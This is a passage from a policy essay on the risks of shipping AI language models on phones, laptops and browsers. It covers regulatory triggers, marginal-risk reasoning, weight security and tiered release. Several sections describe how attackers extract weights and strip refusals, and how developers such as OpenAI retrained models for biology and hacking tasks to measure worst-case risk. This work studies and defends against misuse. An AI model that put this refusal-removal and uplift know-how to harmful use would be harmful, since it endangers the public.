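He doesn't discuss models inside apps, and the government doesn't appear to have said how it would treat them. A device-shipped model would still be subject to review if the exclusion depends on a developer's decision to publish, but it might not be if officials think testing safeguards is pointless once outsiders have the weights. This hardly matters for the models on phones today, because the review is aimed at highly capable frontier models.

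MacCarthy argues that testing is still useful, noting that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. That is true, but a company that hosts a model can refuse a fine-tuning job or close the customer's account, and it can do neither when the weights are on someone's disk. His argument about enforcement applies better to devices. He thinks a ban on a dangerous open model could work because most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or from cloud companies, which the law can reach. A ban on a device-shipped model would be even easier to enforce at first, because a single company distributes it and can use an update to remove every copy still in the product.

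Congress could also override the state AI laws. In March, Cooley reported that the White House was urging Congress to do so, and advised companies to keep complying unless Congress or the courts intervened.

### China's filing regime

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public are exempt. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures set no threshold for computation or parameters.

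The measures don't distinguish between a model on a server and one on a phone. A writing assistant built into a phone is a service to the public in the ordinary sense of the words, so the duty to file probably applies wherever the model runs.

The phone maker Xiaomi obtained approval for its language model in 2024, and vivo, another phone maker, has filed BlueLM, a family that includes models small enough to run on its phones. The lists published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, give each model's name, company and filing date, but not where it runs. Because both companies also use servers, their filings don't show that a model running entirely on the device would have to be filed.

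Apple's experience suggests the same. The Information reported in February 2025 that Apple and Alibaba had submitted jointly developed iPhone features to the regulator for approval. Apple runs much of its AI on the device, though these features may also have needed servers.

Under these rules, a company that builds an app on a model is offering a service to the public, but a company that only posts the model's weights for download isn't obviously doing so. In 2024, TC260-003, a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, required providers that used another company's foundation model to choose one that was already on file. A small firm therefore couldn't put just any open model in its app. The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, may have dropped this requirement.

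The 2024 document also required a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Like Samsung's benchmarks, these tests measure the model as the company offers it, so a Chinese filing is not evidence of worst-case testing.

### How the triggers compare

| Rule | Act that triggers it | Models it reaches | A model installed on a consumer's device |
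|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Making a frontier model available to a third party | Above 10^26 operations | Deployed, but current models are too small |
| 2023 executive order, revoked | None for release; it called for a study of widely available weights | At least tens of billions of parameters, with serious risks | Probably not what NTIA meant by open |
| January 2025 export rule, rescinded | Sending unpublished weights abroad | Above 10^26 operations and at least as capable as the best open-weight model | Exported if the device is abroad, and probably not published |
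| Federal review in 2026 | Voluntary; the terms are not public | Frontier models, apparently not open-weight ones | Unknown |
| China's interim measures | Offering a generative AI service to the public | Any size | Probably part of a service that needs filing |

None of these regimes clearly classifies a model shipped on devices as published. Under the American rules in the table, an American company can put an unusually capable 4-billion-parameter model on every phone it sells in the United States without a report, a licence or a test. To offer the same phone in China, it would probably have to file the model first, but the assessment would mostly cover the model's responses to ordinary users.

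## Judging the added risk when similar open models already exist

NTIA's argument against restricting open weights is also the best defence of putting small models on phones and laptops. If anyone can already download an open-weight model that does the same things, a copy inside a browser gives a criminal almost nothing new. That is probably true of most models on devices today. But whether a model adds risk can depend on which tools it is compared with. The argument also doesn't cover harms that depend on where a model is rather than on how capable it is.

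### What marginal risk means

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. For one kind of harm, over a fixed period, it is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the new model available − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The baseline is the existing models and tools that people would use if the new model were not released. Added risk has to be calculated separately for each type of harm, since the same model might add nothing to the danger of biological weapons but a good deal to the danger of fraud. Added risk can also be negative. For example, Gemini Nano helps Chrome detect scams, so it could prevent more fraud than it enables.

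The idea entered the debate about open models through a policy brief that, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), invited people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into six steps, which they based on the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

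1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two harms. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use language models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use the result. Many of these models already ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, so they thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, but not too late to act against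 versions made for abuse.

Verdicts like these go out of date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, keeps a running list of findings called *Open-weight models*. It includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Researchers used the model to turn newly published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. This was the work of researchers rather than criminals, and writing an attack is a different task from finding a flaw. Still, it would be hard to call the added cybersecurity risk of open models low today just because it was low in 2024.

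In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, to which experts from about 30 countries contributed, described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead presents marginal risk as one possible approach, calls it complex in practice and warns that small increases can add up. Its glossary defines the term as the risk added by "the deployment or release of a model". The report uses the idea only to discuss open-weight models, but the definition also covers a model inside an app, whether or not installing it counts as a release.

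### One model, three baselines

Suppose that a company wants to ship a 3-billion-parameter model somewhat better than open models of its size, and that outsiders will be able to extract it. The harm considered here is one year of fraud committed through written messages. All figures in this example are invented.

There are 1,000 fraudsters, and each uses the most effective tool they can get. A fraudster causes $20,000 of losses in the year with the best open model of the same size, and $26,000 with the shipped model. The company will accept at most $1 million of added losses.

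If open models of the same size are the only alternative, all 1,000 fraudsters switch to the shipped model and each does $6,000 more damage. But perhaps 700 of them can run or rent a large open model and cause $40,000 of losses each. They have no use for the shipped model, so only the other 300 switch. Of those 300, perhaps 200 can cause $30,000 of losses each with a hosted model, despite its safeguards, or with ordinary software, which leaves 100 who switch.

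| Baseline (invented figures) | Losses without the shipped model | Losses with it | Added losses | Acceptable to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models of the same size | $20.0 million | $26.0 million | $6.0 million | No |
| Open models of any size | $34.0 million | $35.8 million | $1.8 million | No |
| All tools, including hosted models | $36.0 million | $36.6 million | $0.6 million | Yes |

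The shipped model is the same in every row, but it passes only in the last row. Although fraud is worst there, most fraudsters already have something better, which is why the model passes.

The widest baseline, which counts every other available tool, is the right one in principle because those tools would exist without the new model. It is also the easiest to misuse in practice. A company could point out that a hosted frontier model does everything a 3-billion-parameter model can do, and conclude that its own model adds no risk. But the hosted model refuses some requests, and its developer can ban the people who make them. A fair comparison has to count only the help that misusers would actually get. It would also be a mistake to assume that hosted models give them no help. Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating closed models as inherently safe, because their safeguards fail too.

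Large open models should also count for less as alternatives. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that running and retraining the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits their direct misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. Others can still use a hosted copy that such a group has stripped of its safeguards, but someone who wants to work alone, offline and without paying anyone must mostly choose among other small models. The narrow baseline overstates the added risk from fraudsters as a whole, but it may be about right for that person.

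Even a perfect comparison of models' abilities would not account for how many people use them. Suppose the shipped model were no better than open models of its size, but its presence on every new laptop led 50 more people to attempt fraud, each causing $20,000 in losses. That would add $1 million in losses, the company's whole allowance. It is unknown whether anything like this happens with real products. Most people who would commit fraud can probably download an open model, but using a writing tool that is already open on the screen takes less effort.

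### How good the baseline is in 2026

When a shipped model has an open-weight parent, as Gemini Nano 4 does on Android, the narrowest comparison is with that parent. The added risk from the shipped model's abilities should be close to zero unless Google improves it a lot before shipping it. Apple's models have no known open relative, so the comparison has to be with the abilities of other developers' small open models.

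In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a single top gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. The institute's list of findings, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer estimate for consumer hardware. A gaming card has much more memory than a phone, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to models of 3 or 4 billion parameters.

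Epoch AI's data do include some models close to that size. The table gives scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers a broad range of academic subjects. The bottom two rows show hosted models.

| Model | Date | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 7.2 billion | 18% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8.0 billion | 26% | 48% |
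| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 8.2 billion | 61% | 74% |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4.2 billion | 61% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 22 billion | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Not given | 49% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not given | 85% | 87% |

Hunyuan 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, is about the size of the larger model in Chrome. Fifteen months after GPT-4o came out, Hunyuan 4B beat it by 12 points on the science questions but trailed it by 22 points on the broader test. Small models seem to catch up sooner in reasoning than in breadth of knowledge, which fits with their having less room to store facts. For misuse, the size of the gap therefore depends on whether the harmful task needs reasoning or knowledge.

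Good independent measurements of the small open models of 2026 are hard to find. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, claims that Google's Gemma 4 E4B matches GPT-4o while running entirely on a phone. That would matter here because the Full version of Gemini Nano 4 derives from the same model. But his comparison relies on HumanEval, an old test of short programming problems, and a good score on it doesn't show that two models are equally capable in general.

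A somewhat larger model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, provides better evidence. It scores 144.9 in the May 2026 table of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's flagship in February 2025, scores 142.0. The margins of error overlap, so the two are best treated as equal. Qwen 3.5 Flash's listed name indicates 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion at a time. Alibaba runs it on its own servers, but the design is much like that of Apple's 20-billion-parameter model, which also uses only some of its parameters at a time. A model built this way can apparently match a flagship from a year earlier, so Apple's model is not necessarily weak just because it fits on a phone.

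When size isn't limited, the best open models are even closer to the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put their average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index. It puts the lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap has therefore been roughly steady over the past year.

Open models are further behind in hacking. Epoch AI estimates that they trail the frontier by six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months.

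These figures should make a company less worried about the abilities of a small shipped model, but any test with a maximum score will eventually make models look alike. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses research showing that models built with little computing power converge with frontier models on such tests, because the frontier models get close to the maximum earlier and then can gain little more. Two models that both score 95% on an exam may still differ greatly on a long, difficult task. A company that wants to show that its model adds no risk should therefore use tests on which existing models still score well below the maximum.

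An assessment of added risk should also name the existing open models it has in mind, because knowing only that some exist tells us very little. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ too much in ability and risk to count as one class.

### Whether a short lead matters

If a company ships a model that is better than any open model, it can still argue that an equally good open model will arrive in four months, so its release adds harm only for those four months.

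That can be right for a harm that stays about the same from month to month, such as fraud. The argument is poor when applied to cyberattacks, because defenders use the delay. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for people with access to the best closed systems to strengthen their defences before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. A hospital that needs six months to update its systems is much worse off if attackers get their tools after two months.

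The argument also uses the wrong delay. Four months is how long an open model of any size takes to catch up, and that model may need a rack of expensive chips. An open model with the same ability that runs on a phone will usually take longer to appear. Shipping a model might also shorten that delay, because rivals who extract it can study it or train their own models on its answers.

### Ten steps, each of them small

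If each release is compared only with what already exists, risk can increase greatly without anyone ever approving a large increase. Suppose companies allow any release that adds less than 10% to the expected harm from one kind of misuse, and ten successive releases each add 5% to the level just before it. The numbers are again invented, and expected harm starts at 100.

| Release | Expected harm | Increase over the previous level | Increase since the start |
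|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.0 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 110.3 | 5% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 115.8 | 5% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 121.6 | 5% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 127.6 | 5% | 27.6% |
| 6 | 134.0 | 5% | 34.0% |
| 7 | 140.7 | 5% | 40.7% |
| 8 | 147.7 | 5% | 47.7% |
| 9 | 155.1 | 5% | 55.1% |
| 10 | 162.9 | 5% | 62.9% |

Every release passes when the company compares it with the previous one. If all ten companies had instead compared their releases with the starting baseline, only the first would have passed. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues warn about added risk accumulating in this way.

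Defenders of the method have two decent replies. First, refusing a release may achieve nothing. The company considering the seventh step didn't cause the first six, and if it holds back, a competitor will probably take the step instead. Second, society adapts. Banks improve their fraud checks and email services improve their filters, so a given level of ability does less harm over time. Kapoor and colleagues include new defences in their method for this reason. A company that judged every model against the world of 2023 would withhold models that make no practical difference.

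The first reply is correct for a single company but not for a regulator, who can stop all ten releases. It also assumes that a competitor would go ahead, which companies have an obvious interest in believing. The second reply is persuasive for fraud and spam, where defenders can learn from many small incidents. It is much less persuasive for a pandemic, where the first success could kill millions and defenders would have little chance to adapt beforehand.

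So it makes sense to use different rules for different harms. For common harms with limited damage, a developer can reasonably compare its model with what people already have and check the total added risk every year or so. Tse and colleagues recommend a periodic review in which developers ask whether the cumulative trend has changed the level of ability at which release is still acceptable. The worst harms should also have a fixed limit that doesn't rise just because someone else has passed it.

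### Companies that cite each other

Added risk is more likely to accumulate if each company can use the others' releases as an excuse. For example, one company might publish a model because a similar one is already on phones, and another might then put a slightly better model on phones because the published one is free to download.

A shipped model should therefore count in other companies' baseline only to the extent that misusers can get at it. The 2024 Gemini Nano counts, since anyone can download the extracted copy. Apple's language models mostly don't, because nobody is known to have extracted them. A rival who cited Apple's 20-billion-parameter model to justify publishing an equally strong one would be comparing a locked model with one that anyone could download.

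Some safety frameworks let a company take its rivals into account, and OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is the most explicit. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the release and conclude that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI is now replacing the framework, so these conditions may not last.

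Google DeepMind's exception for matching other developers' security is looser, since the company doesn't have to stay ahead of them. Anthropic has similar freedom because its commitments can now depend on what its competitors do. Samsung has no capability limits to relax. European law has a similar exemption in Commitment 6.

Tse and colleagues instead base precautions on how close an open model comes to the best closed ones. Under their framework, a joint project of the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, models that exceed the closed frontier get the most intensive testing, while models well below it need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry. By that standard, every model known to run on a phone would get the lightest treatment. The approach suits Z.ai, which publishes some of the strongest open models, but it is also a sensible way to use limited testing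 time. Like the companies' own definitions of "frontier", it has the weakness that ever more capable phone models qualify for light treatment as the best models improve.

Such clauses are defensible because strict safeguards make a product worse for honest users and protect nobody if criminals can get an equally good model elsewhere. A rule that ignored this would mostly penalize the more careful company. OpenAI's conditions are a good response to the danger of a race to weaken safeguards, because they require a public announcement and forbid merely matching the safeguards of the worst competitor. Even so, a company can stay slightly safer than its least careful rival while both become steadily less safe.

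None of these clauses was clearly written for devices. They deal with a rival's dangerous model, and nobody has shown that any model on a phone is dangerous in that sense. For now, a company that ships a small model doesn't need to invoke them.

### The baseline that few evaluations measure

All these arguments rely on a comparison that developers and researchers seldom make. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse, one for each kind of harm, and found that six left out or only partly covered some of the steps. They argued that the studies couldn't, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk, though they didn't call the studies wrong. Two years later, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still fail to test models systematically against existing alternatives.

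Evaluations usually test whether a model can do something harmful. Measuring marginal risk also requires finding out what people could do without it. Researchers could give one group of volunteers the internet and the best existing open models, give another group the new model as well, and compare the results. Kapoor and colleagues mention two studies from 2024 that made part of this comparison and found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting information about biological attacks. Both tested models that are now far out of date, so their results can't settle the question for new ones.

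Trials with volunteers are slow and expensive, but a developer of a small model could learn a lot by running the same automated tests on its own model and the most similar open ones, after removing the refusals from all of them. Small models are cheap to run, and the open ones are free. If the scores were about the same, the developer would have evidence that releasing its model adds little risk, which companies otherwise claim without evidence.

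A comparison made at launch will also become outdated. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the developer makes a material change to the training data, the tools a model can use or how the model reaches people. They wrote this for open-weight models, but moving a hosted model onto devices would be a material change in how it reaches people.

Missing evidence doesn't support either side. Critics who say that small open models are dangerous should have to show what these models add beyond what a search engine provides, and a company that says its model adds nothing should have to show that too. *Beyond the Binary* rightly warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far doesn't prove that open models are safe. The company is better placed to gather the evidence because it has the weights before anyone else.

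Even a good measurement of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't account for dangers no one has thought of yet.

### A model already on the victim's machine

Most of the argument so far assumes that people who misuse a model obtained it themselves. *Living off the Local Model*, a November paper by Fleshman and Lucas (2026), reports that an intruder on someone else's computer can put the browser's own model to harmful use. This was a research demonstration, and it doesn't show that criminals do this.

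Comparing a shipped model's capabilities with those of open models can't reveal this risk. An intruder can find a model as good as Gemini Nano elsewhere, but a Gemma model on a public website isn't on the victim's computer. The intruder would have to copy several gigabytes onto that computer or send the victim's files to a model elsewhere, and either would take effort and create a chance of discovery. The developer of a shipped model has already installed it on a machine that holds the owner's private files.

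The right baseline for this harm is therefore the same computer without a built-in model. The existence of an open-weight relative and the four-month gap between open and closed models make little difference to the result. Two shipped models with identical scores could pose very different risks if one is on a thousand machines and the other on hundreds of millions. Publishing weights openly is normally riskier than shipping them in a browser, but for this harm the ranking reverses, because open publication puts a model only on the machines of people who want one, while a browser also puts it on the machines of people who may not know it is there.

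The harm this adds to each break-in is hard to estimate but probably small at present, because someone who has broken into a computer can already do most of the damage they want, and today's small models make frequent mistakes. The added harm should grow as the models improve and as developers connect them to more of the machine's files and programs, and even a small addition could matter across so many computers.

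The developer has more control here than over extracted copies, because the intruder is using the copy inside the product. An update can restrict which programs may call the model and for what. Removing the model is the surest protection, but Google's setting for this helps only people who know about it. If Chrome asked before downloading the model, people who never use its AI features could decline and avoid the risk.

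## Which capability levels should rule out local deployment

A developer should keep a model off customers' devices once a novice could get real help from its weights in making a known biological or chemical weapon. That is close to the weapons thresholds that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already use, but none of the three states it as a rule for phones, laptops or browsers. The cut-off is an inference from what they require of such a model wherever it runs. It rests on three tests, which are also inferences from existing frameworks:

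- **Security test:** if the developer's framework requires more protection for the weights than a customer's device can give, the developer can't ship them.
- **Safeguard test:** if the model is acceptable only because of filters, identity checks or monitoring on the developer's servers, it fails once shipped.
- **Worst-case test:** the developer removes the refusals, trains the model further for a harmful task and measures the result. The model fails if this version reaches a dangerous level.

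The worst-case test shows what the model can do, and the other two show whether the developer could justify putting a model with those abilities on a device.

### Five security levels and what a device can offer

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights in a report for RAND. Each level is named for the most capable thief that a developer's defences should stop. The last column below adds a rough judgement, not part of their scale, of how each level applies to a copy on a customer's device.

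| Level | Thief it should stop | Could a copy on a customer's device meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not in Chrome; probably on a locked phone |
| 2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort | Perhaps on a locked phone, for a while |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies | No |
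| 5 | The same agencies when the weights are a top priority | No |

The scale suits a company that keeps its weights on its own premises, where a thief usually has to break in unnoticed. A phone's owner already has the weights file, can attack it for months without being detected, and needs to succeed only once.

Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano doesn't meet level 1, because a pseudonymous user extracted it in 2024. Apparently no one has extracted Apple's language model so far, so a locked phone might meet level 2. It is much less likely to meet level 3, because the kind of professional team described in the EU's Code of Practice could buy hundreds of phones and take them apart.

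Developers are moving the weights they most want to protect away from personal devices. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops but will increasingly confine them to data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes what level 5 would require, including purpose-built facilities, strictly separated systems, fixed software and one-way data links. A phone that installs new apps every week falls far short of these requirements.

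Google DeepMind recommends at least an enhanced security level 2 for models at any of its critical capability levels. A customer's device can't provide that security, so by the security test Google should not ship such a model on devices. But Google allows exceptions, so this cut-off is only a default. The test can't be applied to the lower, tracked weapons level, because Google recommends no security level for it.

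Anthropic's cut-off for local deployment would be its lowest weapons threshold, because the ASL-3 protections it applies there are incompatible with putting the model's weights on customers' devices.

OpenAI's conduct is the best guide to the capability level at which it would withhold a model's weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's definition of its High capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" (help they would not otherwise have had) towards making known biological threats. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and the first question it addresses in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is whether an attacker could train the model to reach High. The company concluded that an attacker couldn't, so it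 did not have to say whether it would otherwise have withheld the weights.

### Safeguards left behind on the server

A model passes the safeguard test if the developer's argument that the hosted version is safe enough still holds without any of the protections that run on the developer's servers.

In July 2026 Meta rated its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk before mitigations, and released it because the mitigations reduced that risk. If much of the reduction came from filters and monitoring on Meta's servers, the same model would be too risky to release on phones. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent, another hosted system, as High in biology, so it would probably be too risky as well.

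Tse and colleagues make the same point about open weights. Their framework accompanies a more general one, which relies on three measures for models of intermediate risk: checking who the users are, restricting inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model. They point out that all three depend on the developer controlling the interface between users and the model.

Filters inside an app count as a safeguard only against people who misuse the app without modifying it, so the test is strictest for harms that one capable group could cause with one extracted copy of the model. The developer can still count anything the model itself lacks, such as knowledge the developer filtered out of the training data.

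### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company retrained the model as an attacker could after downloading it. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this measure flawed because it doesn't account for such retraining.

OpenAI's researchers worked on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and left out the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which is closer in size to the models on phones. They assumed an attacker with strong machine-learning skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch.

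First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none of them. Its general abilities survived. Then they trained separate versions for biology and hacking:

- For biology, the model learned to search the web while it worked through questions from public and internal collections. OpenAI's o3 model also planted errors in laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments), and gpt-oss practised finding them.
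- For hacking, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to defeat some deliberately weak piece of software or encryption to find a hidden text. It had a command line and a web browser, and the researchers blocked sites that gave away the answers.

They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability level. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals and added the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to the comparison.

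| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how about biological threats | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Diagnosing failed experiments, from unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
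| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |

Retraining improved the biology results a lot, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It exceeded the approximate expert score of 20% on the long written answers, but fell short of the expert reference score of 54% on finding errors in protocols.

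Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The model mostly failed because it managed its time and tools badly, and more practice on hacking challenges didn't fix that. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live system.

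OpenAI released the weights after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored the same as gpt-oss or close to it.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it doesn't show where the threshold for High is. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. One of METR's most urgent requests was for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them, so outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came. The margin may not have been large, because o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests. For that reason, METR considered the fourth test, on protocol errors, especially important to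 the verdict.

The study could overstate or understate the risk. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the other open models, so gpt-oss probably added less to what was already available than the table suggests. On the other hand, they had limited specialist data and simple tools, and they didn't try putting back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. METR notes that the exercise also excluded richer actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result.

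Anyone with a usable copy of a model extracted from a device could follow the same procedure. Developers of small models have less excuse for skipping it, because their models cost less to retrain.

### Tests of newer and smaller models

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, describes a similar study of two newer open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company retrained both to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. They offered no help beyond what existing open models give. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

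As described, this was a weaker test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained the models to comply, but it doesn't mention training them to become better at harmful tasks, and it gives no scores. It did consider whether Inkling's accessibility and ease of customisation might make harmful abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues say their own study left out such factors.

Meta's Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, is closer to what laptops may soon carry. It is an open-weight model of about 30 billion parameters, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark and compressed to under 20 GB so that it runs on good consumer hardware. In Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card*, the company explains that the model falls outside its definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence". The copy of the card in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer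 30B* gives these scores, with the much larger open model Kimi K3 for context:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
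| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Finding errors in protocols | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta concluded that the chemical and biological risk was moderate or lower, since Muse Glimmer is roughly in line with open models of its size and weaker than larger ones. Most rows support this, but the gap to Kimi K3 varies a lot. It is 17 points in molecular biology and less than 2 in finding errors in protocols, the skill that METR had singled out a year earlier. Meta's 80% should not be compared with the expert score of 54%, because OpenAI used its own short-answer version of the test. A model small enough to run on a good laptop can apparently come close to a very large one on some of the relevant skills.

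Meta inferred that Muse Glimmer would rate moderate or lower for hacking because Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model, had the same rating. It didn't rely on a separate test. This is reasonable for a distilled model if the developer has tested the larger one thoroughly. But the card doesn't describe any retraining for harmful tasks, so it doesn't show what Muse Glimmer could do in the worst case.

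### Proposals for tiered release

Several proposals add steps between keeping a model on a server and publishing its weights. None includes a step for models shipped inside products, so we can again only infer how they would treat such models.

Tse and colleagues, whose framework dates from November 2026, sort models into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does with the weights | Shipping on devices (inferred) |
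|---|---|---|
| Green | Publishes them, if the risk is broadly acceptable even from uncensored or maliciously retrained versions | Acceptable |
| Yellow | Restricts or stages access, for example through vetted researchers, approved downloads or hosting while it evaluates release | Not acceptable in a product for the general public |
| Red | Suspends or postpones release | Not acceptable |

The zone depends on where and how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after retraining, and how well society can withstand the harm. Open weights make the first two worse, because people can run the model anywhere without oversight and every kind of attacker can get it at once. A professional team can also strip the safeguards and repost the model for people who lack the skill. Tse and colleagues therefore want a lower threshold for open weights than for hosted models, so the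 same abilities could be acceptable on a server but too dangerous to publish. They don't say how much lower the threshold should be.

They define an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, and they mention on-device use only as a benefit of openness. A locked phone model would not strictly meet that definition, and today's phone models are also too far behind the frontier to be covered. But the reasons for the lower threshold apply to any model shipped on a device if somebody can extract it.

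Shipping a model on devices also suits the yellow zone poorly. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 by letting vetted security partners test it first, then widening access, and publishing the weights last. A browser maker could ship a model to a small share of its users first, which would help it find ordinary faults but wouldn't limit who eventually gets the weights, because any of those users could copy the file.

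*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, was written in July 2025 and posted online in February 2026. It proposes keeping most models open. For models above a safety threshold that are still valuable to science, it suggests letting only credentialed researchers download them, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with patient data. It also suggests sandboxes, where researchers can work with a model without getting the weights. It accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

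A browser doesn't require credentials, so a model inside it belongs in the open tier whatever its licence. *Beyond the Binary* gives little weight to licences, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although their terms forbade it. It leaves government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes tiers of access that would allow open weights for deliberately limited models used for learning, require registration and other controls as research models become more capable, and rule out public downloads near the frontier. A model's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors indicate different tiers, the highest one applies.

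Toh and Jain put any system offered for autonomous operation in the top tier. This rule would matter for phones, where assistants increasingly act for their owners. Read literally, it would bar public downloads of Muse Glimmer, which Meta built for autonomous tasks on consumer hardware and rated as moderate risk or lower. That seems too strict for a model that can book train tickets but would be little help in making weapons. Autonomy is a good reason to test a phone model more carefully, but it shouldn't be enough on its own to rule out local deployment.

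### Two models put through the tests

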